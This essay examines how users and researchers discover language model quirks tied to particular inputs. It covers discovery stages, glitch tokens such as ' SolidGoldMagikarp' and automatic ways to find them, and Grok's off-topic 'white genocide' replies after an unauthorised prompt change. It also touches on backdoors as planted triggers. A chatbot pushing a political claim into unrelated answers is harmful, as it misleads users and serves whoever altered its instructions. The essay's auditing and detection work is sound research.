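# How the public discovers language model behaviour that depends on particular inputs

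## What an input-conditioned quirk is, and what it takes to discover one

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and machine translation runs on closely related models. Sometimes such a system works normally for nearly everyone and behaves oddly only when the input has one particular feature. For example, a computer engineer found that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into the English "congratulations" when the writer was addressing people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and got the same reversal for some other nations. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and fourteen others in which users noticed software behaving wrongly.

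Behaviour of this sort is an input-conditioned quirk. The feature that switches it on (here, the country) is the trigger, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition compares two probabilities:

P(odd behaviour, given the trigger) is much larger than P(odd behaviour, given no trigger).

"Much larger" is a judgement, and there is no agreed threshold. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, 100 of which contain a certain rare word. It replies in verse to 30% of the messages with the word and to one in 10,000 of the others. The ratio is 3,000 to 1, which is a quirk by any standard. Yet the operator's logs would hold about 130 replies in verse, of which only 30 were to messages with the word. The quirk raises the overall rate from 0.010% to 0.013%, and an engineer who picks one of the verse replies at random has less than a one in four chance of finding the rare word in the message.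 A user who includes the word in a few messages will probably see the quirk, even though it barely changes the average.

The two sets of inputs should also differ as little as possible apart from the suspected trigger. If people mostly use the rare word when talking about poetry, for example, the topic may be causing the behaviour rather than the word.

### Where an odd reply can come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Occasionally the vocabulary includes a token that was nearly or wholly absent from the training text. Such a token, called a glitch token, produces erratic output. A model's weights are the learned numbers that turn a sequence of tokens into a prediction. They make up the model itself, so downloading a model means downloading its weights.

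A commercial chatbot consists of a model's weights and a service layer, which is everything the operator runs around those weights. The service layer can include filters that block or replace text, routers that select which of several models will answer, and billing rules. It also usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the operator places before the user's message. The model processes the system prompt together with that message, but the user normally does not see it.

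A bot might change the subject whenever a user names a certain town. Three possible causes would look the same in the chat window. The training text may have paired the town with evasive answers, leaving the habit in the model's weights. The operator may have written "do not discuss this town" in the system prompt. Or a filter may watch for the name and substitute a stock reply, in which case the model may have written a good answer that nobody saw.

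If the weights are public, an outsider can run the model without the operator's layer and see whether the evasion persists. If it does, the weights are enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the operator's layer is the more likely cause, provided the operator was serving the same weights. With a closed model, the outsider can only try other ways of reaching it, such as the API, where the operator may also run filters. The model and the operator's layer can also produce the behaviour together, since an instruction that has little effect on one model may make another behave strangely. Auditors have begun to test the surrounding software in its own right. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a method for testing AI agents by changing the harness, the software around the model, and recording how the agent's behaviour changes.

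### Kinds of trigger, and things that resemble a quirk

Some quirks are triggered only by an exact string, and changing one letter makes the behaviour disappear. Such a trigger is easy to identify once someone has hit it, but for most strings hardly anyone will. Other quirks are triggered by a topic. Many users will run into these because any wording that touches the topic may trigger the behaviour, but the topic's boundaries are unclear and two users may disagree about what they ran into.

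Other triggers lie outside the message. One is a user setting, such as a chosen language, a subscription or the bot's stored memory of earlier chats. Another is the channel through which the message arrives, as when Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 came from the bot that answers posts on X. If a user copies a prompt into a forum for others to try, the copied prompt doesn't include the trigger. When everyone else gets a normal reply, they are likely to conclude that the user made a mistake or made it up.

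User settings are likely to matter more as services adapt to the individual. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that a personalised system has no single stable behaviour to audit, because its behaviour shifts with each user's history. An auditor who starts every test from a blank account will miss whatever depends on that history. Cha cites a study in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people whose names suggested that they were Black, and *Little Women* to those with women's names. Cha's paper is a position paper with no measurements of its own, but the concern follows from how the audits work.

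Three other things can be mistaken for a quirk with an innocent trigger. A general fault occurs at about the same rate whatever the input, so the two probabilities in the definition are roughly equal. An ordinary error is a single bad output that may never recur, even for the same user with the same prompt, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. A planted trigger is one that someone built in on purpose, and it is usually called a backdoor when it is also concealed and harmful.

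People cannot tell from the probabilities whether a trigger was planted or accidental, because the difference lies in how it came about. Users often guess at a trigger's origin but often cannot confirm it. From about 2011, small businesses on the review site Yelp claimed that their good reviews disappeared after they turned down a sales call about advertising. They suspected that Yelp had deliberately made refusal a trigger for removing the reviews. Other users thought that Yelp's filter was reacting to reviewers with no picture, few friends or very short reviews. The owners' lawsuits failed, according to Shen and colleagues because they lacked scientific evidence, and the suspicion was never proved.

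Accidental firing is when the behaviour appears for a user who did not know about the trigger and, if someone planted it, was not its target. This is the main way the public could stumble on a trigger that its maker meant to keep secret.

### Five steps, five dates

"Users discovered it within days" can mean several things. It helps to split discovery into steps:

1. A user meets the behaviour.
2. Someone recognises it as odd, and not as a passing error or simply how the product works.
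3. Someone reports it, to the public or to the operator.
4. Someone isolates the trigger, by changing the input until the behaviour appears and disappears on demand.
5. Someone establishes the cause, in the weights, the system prompt or elsewhere in the service layer.

Different people may take different steps, and a case can stall after any of them. The order can also vary, since an operator who can read the system prompt may know the cause before any user has found the exact trigger. Shen and colleagues follow a campaign through to a repair, using slightly different stages: initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. For judging how fast people discover quirks, it is more useful to separate encountering a quirk from recognising it, and finding its trigger from finding its cause.

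The dates can be far apart. A well-documented case involves image software rather than a language model, but the steps are the same. In January 2019 a Twitter user pointed out that the site's automatic preview of a press photograph had cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men. Few people joined the discussion. On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague and noticed that the preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture so the two changed sides, and the preview still showed only him.

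Thousands of users joined in, and some of their tests were quite careful. One popular test put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, so the testers swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Swapping the ties was a small example of isolation, which means changing one thing in the picture and keeping the rest the same to see whether the result changes.

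On 1 October, Twitter explained that its software centred each preview on the spot where it predicted people would look, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023). The explanation described the mechanism but did not establish that the bias was systematic. A handful of striking pictures could not establish that either, as one user had objected at the time. Another user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs, which was better evidence but still a small sample. In May 2021, a larger study from inside the company, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), found systematic disparities and identified a contributing cause called argmax bias. The software scored each region and built the crop around the single highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.49, to use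 invented numbers, the preview would show only the first person. Twitter dropped the algorithm that same month.

The company gave its explanation thirteen days after Madland's post. The cause was measured about eight months after the post and about 28 months after the complaint about the women's heads. The full discovery lag is the time from a quirk's first occurrence to a stated step: first public report, isolation or explanation. None of these intervals is the full lag, because nobody recorded the first bad crop. The first occurrence typically goes unrecorded, so most published lags are measured from a later date.

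Recognition is the easiest step to overlook in an account of discovery, because an encounter that nobody recognises leaves no record. An experiment with an image generator suggests how recognition can fail. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, had 45 students look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, using a tool that could show the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside the pictures for "Indian people", which were plainly of better quality. Of the 164 reports that the students filed, 74% compared the outputs of different prompts. The researchers had told these students to look for biases and given them examples, whereas an ordinary user is busy with another task and has only one output, with nothing to compare it to.

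Reporting is not much more reliable. Dozens of the students' reports were hard to interpret, even though the form had questions about what they had seen, why it could be harmful, and who it could harm.

Isolation takes more trials than most people expect when the behaviour is intermittent. With the earlier bot, which breaks into verse 30% of the time, a user who deletes the rare word and then gets five normal replies has shown little, because five in a row would occur 17% of the time with the word still in place. It takes nine in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

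### What users catch that experts miss

Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the process in which users detect, investigate and make sense of harmful machine behaviour during ordinary use. They claim that users find things professional auditors miss, partly because some behaviour only arises, or only looks harmful, in settings the auditors did not think to simulate. Auditors may also lack the background to know where to look. Users can test each other's guesses, and they don't work from a task list that reflects the developers' blind spots. One example is Twitter's cropping software, which the company said it had tested for bias before using it. In another case, drawn from earlier interviews with developers, a team spent months removing race and gender bias from an image-captioning system and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues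 as "churches".

The evidence consists of the fifteen cases, four of them described in depth: the two complaints about Twitter's previews, the Yelp dispute, and Booking.com, where guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases that at least one of them already knew, then searched news and social media for more. The cases show that users sometimes catch what professionals let through, but not how often, because the sample could not include faults that nobody noticed or that users noticed but told no one about. Shen and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and its assumptions as untested. Several of the everyday users were academics who study technology, and they went on to run formal studies of what they had found by chance. Defining the practice by everyday use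 rather than lack of expertise is reasonable, but it makes the cases weaker evidence about the general public.

The attention a complaint received was a poor guide to whether the fault was real. The Booking.com guests were right but got little publicity, while the business owners on Yelp got a great deal and never proved their case. The two complaints about Twitter concerned the same algorithm, but only one became widely known. The paper discusses several possible explanations, including the news climate of 2020, and leaves the question open.

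Their distinction between instance-based and comparison-based auditing matters a good deal for language models. In instance-based auditing, a single output is enough to support a complaint, as when Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas". Comparison-based auditing needs many outputs and some statistics. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement about arrest records, that one advertisement proved nothing, so she had to search for many names and compare how often such advertisements appeared. One screenshot may be enough to show that a chatbot says something absurd, but a quirk that only slants its answers has to be found by comparison, and no single user is well placed to see it.

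Li and colleagues later studied what happens after the first report. They collected 17,984 tweets from four audits by users, including the Twitter one, and found people doing five things: proposing explanations, gathering evidence, spreading the word, supplying context, and expressing outrage. Spreading the word and expressing outrage seemed especially important for getting an answer from a company or a government, while careful testing alone did less.

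Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All 12 had already tried involving users, so they are hardly a neutral sample. They agreed that their own teams had blind spots, but many user reports lacked the detail an engineer would need. A more serious difficulty is that the usual way to handle crowd reports is to follow the majority and discard the lone dissenter, who may be the only person to have seen the problem. An input-conditioned quirk produces this pattern, with one user insisting on something that the others cannot reproduce.

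A company may not act on even a clear report, since eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies prioritise some users' complaints over others'. One called it a matter of "yelling power". Several also feared bad press, and one said user reports would be extremely useful if they went only to the company. When a quirk is reported privately, the company may know when it was first reported, when its trigger was isolated and when its cause was found, without making any of this public.

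## Glitch tokens: strings the model never learned to read

In January 2023, ChatGPT could repeat almost any string, but when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, it answered "distribute". That string is a glitch token. Glitch tokens have exact triggers and a well-understood cause, so it is fairly easy to check who took each step towards discovering them.

### How a token ends up untrained

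Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with a sample of text broken into single bytes (roughly, single characters). A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, joins them into a new unit, and repeats. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the program did this 50,000 times and produced a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The token numbers follow the order of the merges. "GoldMagikarp" is number 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 43,453, so the program built the shorter piece first and attached "Solid" about 1,250 merges later.

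A string gets its own token if it occurs often enough in the sample, even if hardly anyone uses it. SolidGoldMagikarp is the name of a Reddit user who posted in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. The same few names appear there again and again. Willison (2023) reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”* that the forum's most prolific member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts. Other members' names also became tokens, including TheNitromeFan, Adinida and Smartstocks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which pages brought these names into the sample. The source may have been a chart of the top counters or a list of usernames on GitHub.

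The developers then train the model, often on different text. The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them whenever the token appears, which for a common word is millions of times. If the counting threads are missing from the training text, the embedding for " SolidGoldMagikarp" gets few or no adjustments and stays close to its random starting point. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, but one reader searched OpenWebText, a public re-creation of it, and found no instance of " TheNitromeFan".

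This makes the string hard for the model both to read and to write. When the string is in the input, the model receives only token number 43,453, not the letters, and that token's embedding carries almost no information. Writing the string is hard because, at each step of training, the model learns to give less probability to tokens that did not come next, so training only ever lowers the probability of a token that never comes next. Asking a model to repeat a string tests both reading and writing, which is why the request exposes glitch tokens so well.

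Some glitch tokens are leftovers from the merging. The program created " TheNitrome" (number 42,089) as a step towards " TheNitromeFan" (42,090) and kept both, although the shorter piece almost never appears without "Fan". Ordinary words leave such fragments too. OpenWebText contains " practition" as a separate token only 13 times, mostly in misspellings, because "practitioner" has its own token.

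The fault behind a glitch token is in the model's weights, unlike cases where billing software checks for a string. In those cases the service layer does the matching, and the model may be working perfectly.

### The find of January 2023

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across strange replies by accident at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were working on a way to generate prompts that would force a model to produce a chosen output. For this, they sorted the vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, then looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to get an idea of what the cluster was about.

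The clusters mostly made sense, but the same few unrelated strings kept appearing among the tokens nearest their centres. *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that these strings were the ones closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, not the ones with the smallest embeddings, as Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected. In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from that average, while the typical token is 1.003 away, according to their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). A point in the middle of a cloud with thousands of dimensions is near everything, so it appears beside every cluster. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, however, the odd tokens were unusually far from the average.

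They searched the web for the strings, found little, and asked ChatGPT instead, which is when they first saw the behaviour. This reversed the usual order of discovery, because they had a list of exact triggers before they had seen any odd replies.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tried twelve wordings of the request to repeat a string on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. It sometimes replied that it had not heard, and sometimes spelled out an unrelated word. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana." They estimated that about 15% of the replies contained the fragment " newcom", which is not a glitch token and was not in the prompts. The replies also varied between attempts at a setting that should have made them identical. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several replies were almost equally probable and that tiny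 rounding errors determined which one appeared.

Next they ran the test on the whole vocabulary. GPT-3 repeated all but a few thousand tokens correctly. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They sorted these by hand into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The researchers admitted that the line between the groups was fuzzy, and they later added a few tokens to the weird list.

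The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in their follow-up. They gave three models a few examples of strings being repeated correctly and then a new string to repeat.

| Model | Odd tokens | Ordinary words | Random letters and digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

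The random strings were almost certainly not in GPT-J's training data either, yet the model repeated all of them. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a random string into short, familiar pieces. An unfamiliar string therefore causes trouble only when it is a single token.

Readers did much of the work of tracing the strings to their sources. Several came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game, including three nested fragments of the Japanese for "thirty-one". A reader connected these to a dungeon that the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins had sponsored in the game. Ten tokens came from files for the space game Kerbal Space Program, and others from the page code of online shops. The Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, whose username is a glitch token, offered a theory in the comments about how it became one. Another reader explained that GPT-2 and GPT-3 might fail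 differently because GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output tokens. The origin of a few strings, such as a run of question marks and hyphens, remained unknown.

By 14 February ChatGPT had stopped misbehaving on these strings, about a month after the find. The older GPT-3 model went on doing so.

### Did users find them?

Two researchers first found these strings by examining embeddings, though people sometimes credit the discovery to millions of users stumbling on a hidden fault. The embeddings were available only because GPT-2 and GPT-J have public weights. The researchers could not have found " SolidGoldMagikarp" this way with GPT-3 or ChatGPT alone.

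A few other people knew about the string at around the same time. In an exchange on Twitter on 2 February 2023, one person called it a favourite token, credited someone else with it, and suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat it. Another had been using such strings to work out which OpenAI models were related, because some models answered "distribute" and one answered "disperse". This work may predate Rumbelow and Watkins's, but nobody gave a date. These people were enthusiasts who already knew what was in the vocabulary. No complaint has surfaced from an ordinary user who hit one of the strings by chance before January 2023, though some may have done so and said nothing.

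The public got involved after the researchers had published their post. In a thread on the forum Tildes, *SolidGoldMagikarp and other words that cause buggy behavior with ChatGPT*, users quote the post and work through the explanation from there. Once someone had told them which strings to look at, users in large numbers were good at repeating the test and very good at recognising obscure names from games and forums.

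The length of the discovery lag depends on the starting point. By the time of the discovery, GPT-2's vocabulary had been public for about four years, GPT-3, which used the same vocabulary, had been open to outside developers for about two and a half years, and ChatGPT had been available for six or seven weeks. The four-year figure slightly overstates the public's delay, because GPT-2 did not reliably follow instructions, so a failure to repeat a string looked like any of its other failures. Most people could not have recognised the quirk until they had a model that normally did as they asked.

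Anyone could reproduce the fault with one line of text, yet it took two and a half years to be discovered, mainly because hardly anyone types the trigger. A string that is nearly absent from a huge sample of ordinary writing will usually be rare in ordinary messages too. The people most likely to enter one are programmers pasting in a log file or the code of a web page, where the string is one among hundreds and the reply may not depend on it. If the reply does go wrong, it looks like an ordinary error. The wait for an accidental discovery depends on how often people enter the trigger and how many of them recognise the result, and here both numbers were tiny.

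### Finding them automatically

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) described a way to find under-trained tokens without relying on luck. The method picks out candidates from a model's weights, then confirms them with a repeat test. Land and Bartolo applied it to 24 models.

They first discard tokens that the test can't handle, such as fragments of a character and tokens that no input text would ever produce. They then rank the rest by an indicator of how little training each has had. Many models keep separate embeddings for reading and writing. In those, the indicator is the size of the reading embedding. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every number slightly at each step. If the learning rate is η and the decay setting is λ, an embedding that gets no other adjustment has this size after T steps:

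size after T steps = (1 − ηλ)^T × starting size

For example, if ηλ were 0.0001 and T were 50,000 (invented numbers), the embedding would shrink to about 0.7% of its original size, while the embeddings of common words would keep getting new adjustments.

Where a model uses the same embeddings for reading and writing, size is a poor guide, because the writing side adjusts every embedding at every step. But this pushes all the unused tokens in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take some tokens known to be unused, average their embeddings to get a reference u, and measure how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

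distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones and has probably had little training.

Finally, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each with repetitive prompts that would make the model almost certain to produce a normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. To check the 2% cut-off, they tested the entire vocabulary of OLMo, an open model. They confirmed 191 tokens, more than 90% of which were in the top 2%.

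Typically, 5–50% of the candidates were confirmed, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Some models were far outside that range. Jamba had 6 confirmed tokens out of 1,280 candidates, while one version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 had 2,450 out of 2,966. The threshold is strict, and Land and Bartolo note that some tokens pass the repeat test but still cause errors elsewhere.

Their results also provide a good test of the explanation, because several models share a vocabulary but not a training text.

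| Model | Where its vocabulary came from | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | Taken from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Built from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX has very few glitch tokens, and its developers used the same text to build the vocabulary and train the model. OLMo, which uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on other text, has about eighteen times as many. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Whether a string is a glitch token therefore depends on the combination of vocabulary and training text. OLMo's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in it, and their indicators closely matched the counts.

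Some glitch tokens came from a single document. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text used to build its vocabulary. Several of the model's long glitch tokens came from one document demonstrating how long a Java variable name can be. Others, in Swiss German dialect, came from one file of solutions to a word game.

The method needs the weights, so it does not work directly on closed models. But anyone can try the suspect strings it finds on a closed model that shares the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo did this and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings.

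### What newer vocabularies contain

By June 2023, GPT-4 was also failing on part of the counting forum username davidjl123. Willison recorded that when people asked it to repeat " davidjl", it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". This is a milder failure than calling someone a banana. The replies are recognisably similar to the name, and a user might well have mistaken them for typing errors.

People found glitch tokens in the DeepSeek models much sooner. On 26 January 2025, six days after the Chinese company released R1, Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, linked to an exploration of glitch tokens in the two models. The simplest check was to ask the model to output a given string and nothing else. A script could repeat this across the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so finding a glitch token didn't depend on somebody typing it by accident. One of those found was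 " Nameeee", which the models sometimes read as an emoji and sometimes as a piece of mathematics.

OpenAI replaced its vocabulary with a larger one for GPT-4o in 2024, and Chinese spam replaced the counting forum as a source of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens that seemed to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. A commenter on *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* roughly guessed that about a third of the Chinese tokens were spam.

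OpenAI kept this vocabulary for GPT-5 and for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in 2025. Outsiders could therefore examine gpt-oss's embeddings and try what they found on GPT-5. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens with very small embeddings, which had probably never occurred in training. But these were reserved special tokens and raw bytes, which users would hardly ever enter. The strange strings that users could type, such as the names of gambling and pornography sites, had unusually large embeddings, so a search for small ones would have missed them.

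Finke asked the models to translate 50 of the Chinese phrases and name their language, four times each. Of the 49 phrases in his published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which he used as a control, was always right. GPT-5 had evidently learned something about many of the strings, but not enough to handle them reliably. When Finke asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam.

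*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports clusters of objectionable vocabulary in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B that show signs of appearing too often in training, so an embarrassing token is not necessarily under-trained. The paper also lists two newer methods for finding real glitch tokens. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of embeddings, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

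Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the highest counts in *GlitchPatch*. They tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. They called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. Depending on the model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary qualified. This definition is much wider than earlier ones, since it includes words that a model can use correctly but whose letters it miscounts. The higher counts therefore don't show that glitch tokens have become twenty or a hundred times more common since 2024.

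Their repair is more informative than their count because it separates the effect of the token from the effect of the text. It replaces a glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same thing, and this fixed 85% of the failures on average. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but when the name had a space in the middle, it correctly described a library of icons.

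Programmers do type names like that. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and found that 70.7% caused a failure in at least one practical task: answering a question about the thing named, copying text exactly, or completing a name in code. People probably trigger mild glitch tokens by accident quite often. But a wrong description of a software package looks like any other chatbot mistake, and few people would think to try the name again with a space.

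People find such behaviour much faster when the trigger is ordinary text, as a quirk of Claude Opus 5 shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 24 July. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) reports in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* that a thread about the model's strange replies was spreading on X by the night of 27 July and eventually had 187,000 views. The trigger was a phrase such as "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else, and a row of spaced hyphens had a similar effect. *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) describes Reddit users sharing the results, some convinced they were reading other customers' prompts.

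This case is probably not a glitch token, although Tang and colleagues cite it as one. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, thinks the model treated the message as unfinished and continued it. When the message referred to a story or a mathematical proof below, Claude supplied one. That fits Hruss's explanation well and is hard to explain with an untrained token. Everything in the trigger was familiar to both the model and the users, who found the trigger within three days.

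## Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, people who asked the chatbot Grok about baseball, television or a video of a kitten got replies about violence against white farmers in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where users can ask Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post. A bot then posts Grok's reply publicly. The public noticed the behaviour on the day it began, although nothing users typed had triggered it.

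Some of Grok's replies answered the question and then changed the subject. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Other replies ignored the question. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes Grok's reply to a user who wanted to check a claim about the pitcher Max Scherzer's pay. The reply never mentioned baseball. It began, "The claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly debated," and moved on to farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer".

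"White genocide" is the false claim that white South Africans are being exterminated in an organised way. A South African court had called it "imagined" earlier that year. But Musk and President Trump had both repeated it, and on Monday 12 May the US government had welcomed 59 white South Africans as refugees, so people on X were already discussing the claim.

In the oddest exchange, a user wrote "@grok where is this?" under a photograph of a footpath. According to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), Grok replied that the question was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate" and that it could not identify the location. It then added, "On the broader topic implied, farm attacks in South Africa are real and brutal." The user had implied no such topic, and the reply reads as though the model had received text about South Africa along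 with the question.

### From the change to the explanation

According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprints, the trouble started at "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. California is on daylight time in May, so xAI probably meant local time, which would be 6:15 AM in New York. If it did mean PST, the New York time would be 7:15 AM. No outside record of the first odd reply has surfaced, so the time rests on xAI's statement alone.

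NBC News found more than 20 off-topic replies about South Africa in the bot's posts "since Tuesday", the day before xAI's stated start time, according to NBC News Clone's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok brings up South African 'white genocide' claims*, a rewritten copy of the NBC report. The behaviour could therefore have begun earlier than xAI said. But Tuesday may simply be where the reporters started reading, and the off-topic replies that the press dated individually are from Wednesday.

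Users posted screenshots of the replies on Wednesday. The journalist Matt Binder wrote on X that Grok "can't stop talking about South Africa", in a post that Engadget reproduced in *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025). The same day, *Grok is unpromptedly telling X users about South African ‘white genocide’* (Zeff, 2025) reported "dozens" of odd replies. By that evening, Axios could no longer find several of them. SiliconANGLE (2025) also described xAI removing replies in an article updated at 9:51 PM New York time, so the deletions had begun less than 16 hours after the change.

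The behaviour had stopped by then or soon after. 404 Media says it lasted "a few hours", and xAI never gave an end time. Later on Wednesday, at least one of Grok's replies mentioned an update meant to keep it off the subject. On Thursday, Grok answered two Fortune reporters normally and called the genocide claim "widely debunked" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*).

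xAI published its explanation late on Thursday, roughly 40 hours after the change. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of "the Grok response bot" on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's rules.

### The trigger was the channel

The users' questions had almost nothing in common except that people had put them to the @grok bot on X, so that channel seems to have been the trigger. A question about a shortstop could produce a reply about South Africa on 14 May, but would not have done so the next day.

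xAI's statement supports this, because the only prompt it mentions is the bot's. The company's own GitHub page also describes its published prompts as being for "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of that collection, lists separate instructions for different features, so an employee could presumably change the bot's instructions and leave the rest alone.

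Nobody seems to have put the same question to the bot and to Grok's own app at the same moment, which would have shown whether only the bot was affected. The news channel CNBC reproduced the odd replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, but reproducing them in one place doesn't show whether they occurred in the other. No reports of the app misbehaving have come to light, but this is weak evidence that it was unaffected, since conversations there are private.

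It is also unclear how often the behaviour occurred. VentureBeat described odd replies in "nearly every thread", while SiliconANGLE noted that only certain posts triggered them. NBC found that most of the bot's replies over several days did not mention South Africa, but some of those days were before the change.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected a sample of 452,045 Grok replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, or about 5,400 a day. Grok probably posted thousands of replies that Wednesday, so the few dozen about South Africa that reporters counted would be about 1% or less of the day's total. The true share could be much higher, because reporters were looking for examples rather than measuring a rate, and xAI was deleting replies while they looked. xAI could have calculated the rate from its logs but did not publish one.

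### Why people noticed the same day

Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply on X got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. At that rate, 30 strange replies would have had about 1,300 views in total, on a network with hundreds of millions of users.

Because the replies were public, anyone who had seen one odd reply could also open the bot's page and read the others. Aric Toler, a journalist at the New York Times, wrote that he couldn't stop reading the page. NBC's reporters could count cases without asking anybody to send them in. If this had happened in private chats, each user would have seen one baffling answer without knowing that others had got the same.

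The replies were also plainly wrong. Users could see, without expertise or a second output for comparison, that a question about a kitten should not produce an answer about farm murders. A single mention of goblins by ChatGPT, by contrast, could pass for a figure of speech. Users might still have taken one irrelevant answer from Grok for an ordinary error, but not several about the same unrelated subject.

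Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made this argument after testing the bot on Wednesday. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes her test. She posted a photograph she took at a dog show and asked, "is this true?" The answer began with the claim of white genocide. She pointed out that chatbots' wording normally varies a good deal, yet these replies kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them.

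Users could also test Grok quickly, since its median response time in Bobek and colleagues' sample was 2.68 minutes. They asked it about HBO's name changes, a wrestling match, a comic book and a post by the Pope. Few meant to run an experiment, but together they had varied the topic while keeping the channel the same, which was enough to rule out the topic as the trigger.

The subject of the replies probably helped too. They touched on a political story of that week and a cause the company's owner cared about, which gave reporters an obvious reason to write about them. The replies drew plenty of the publicity and outrage that had worked in the campaigns Li and colleagues studied.

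### What only xAI could confirm

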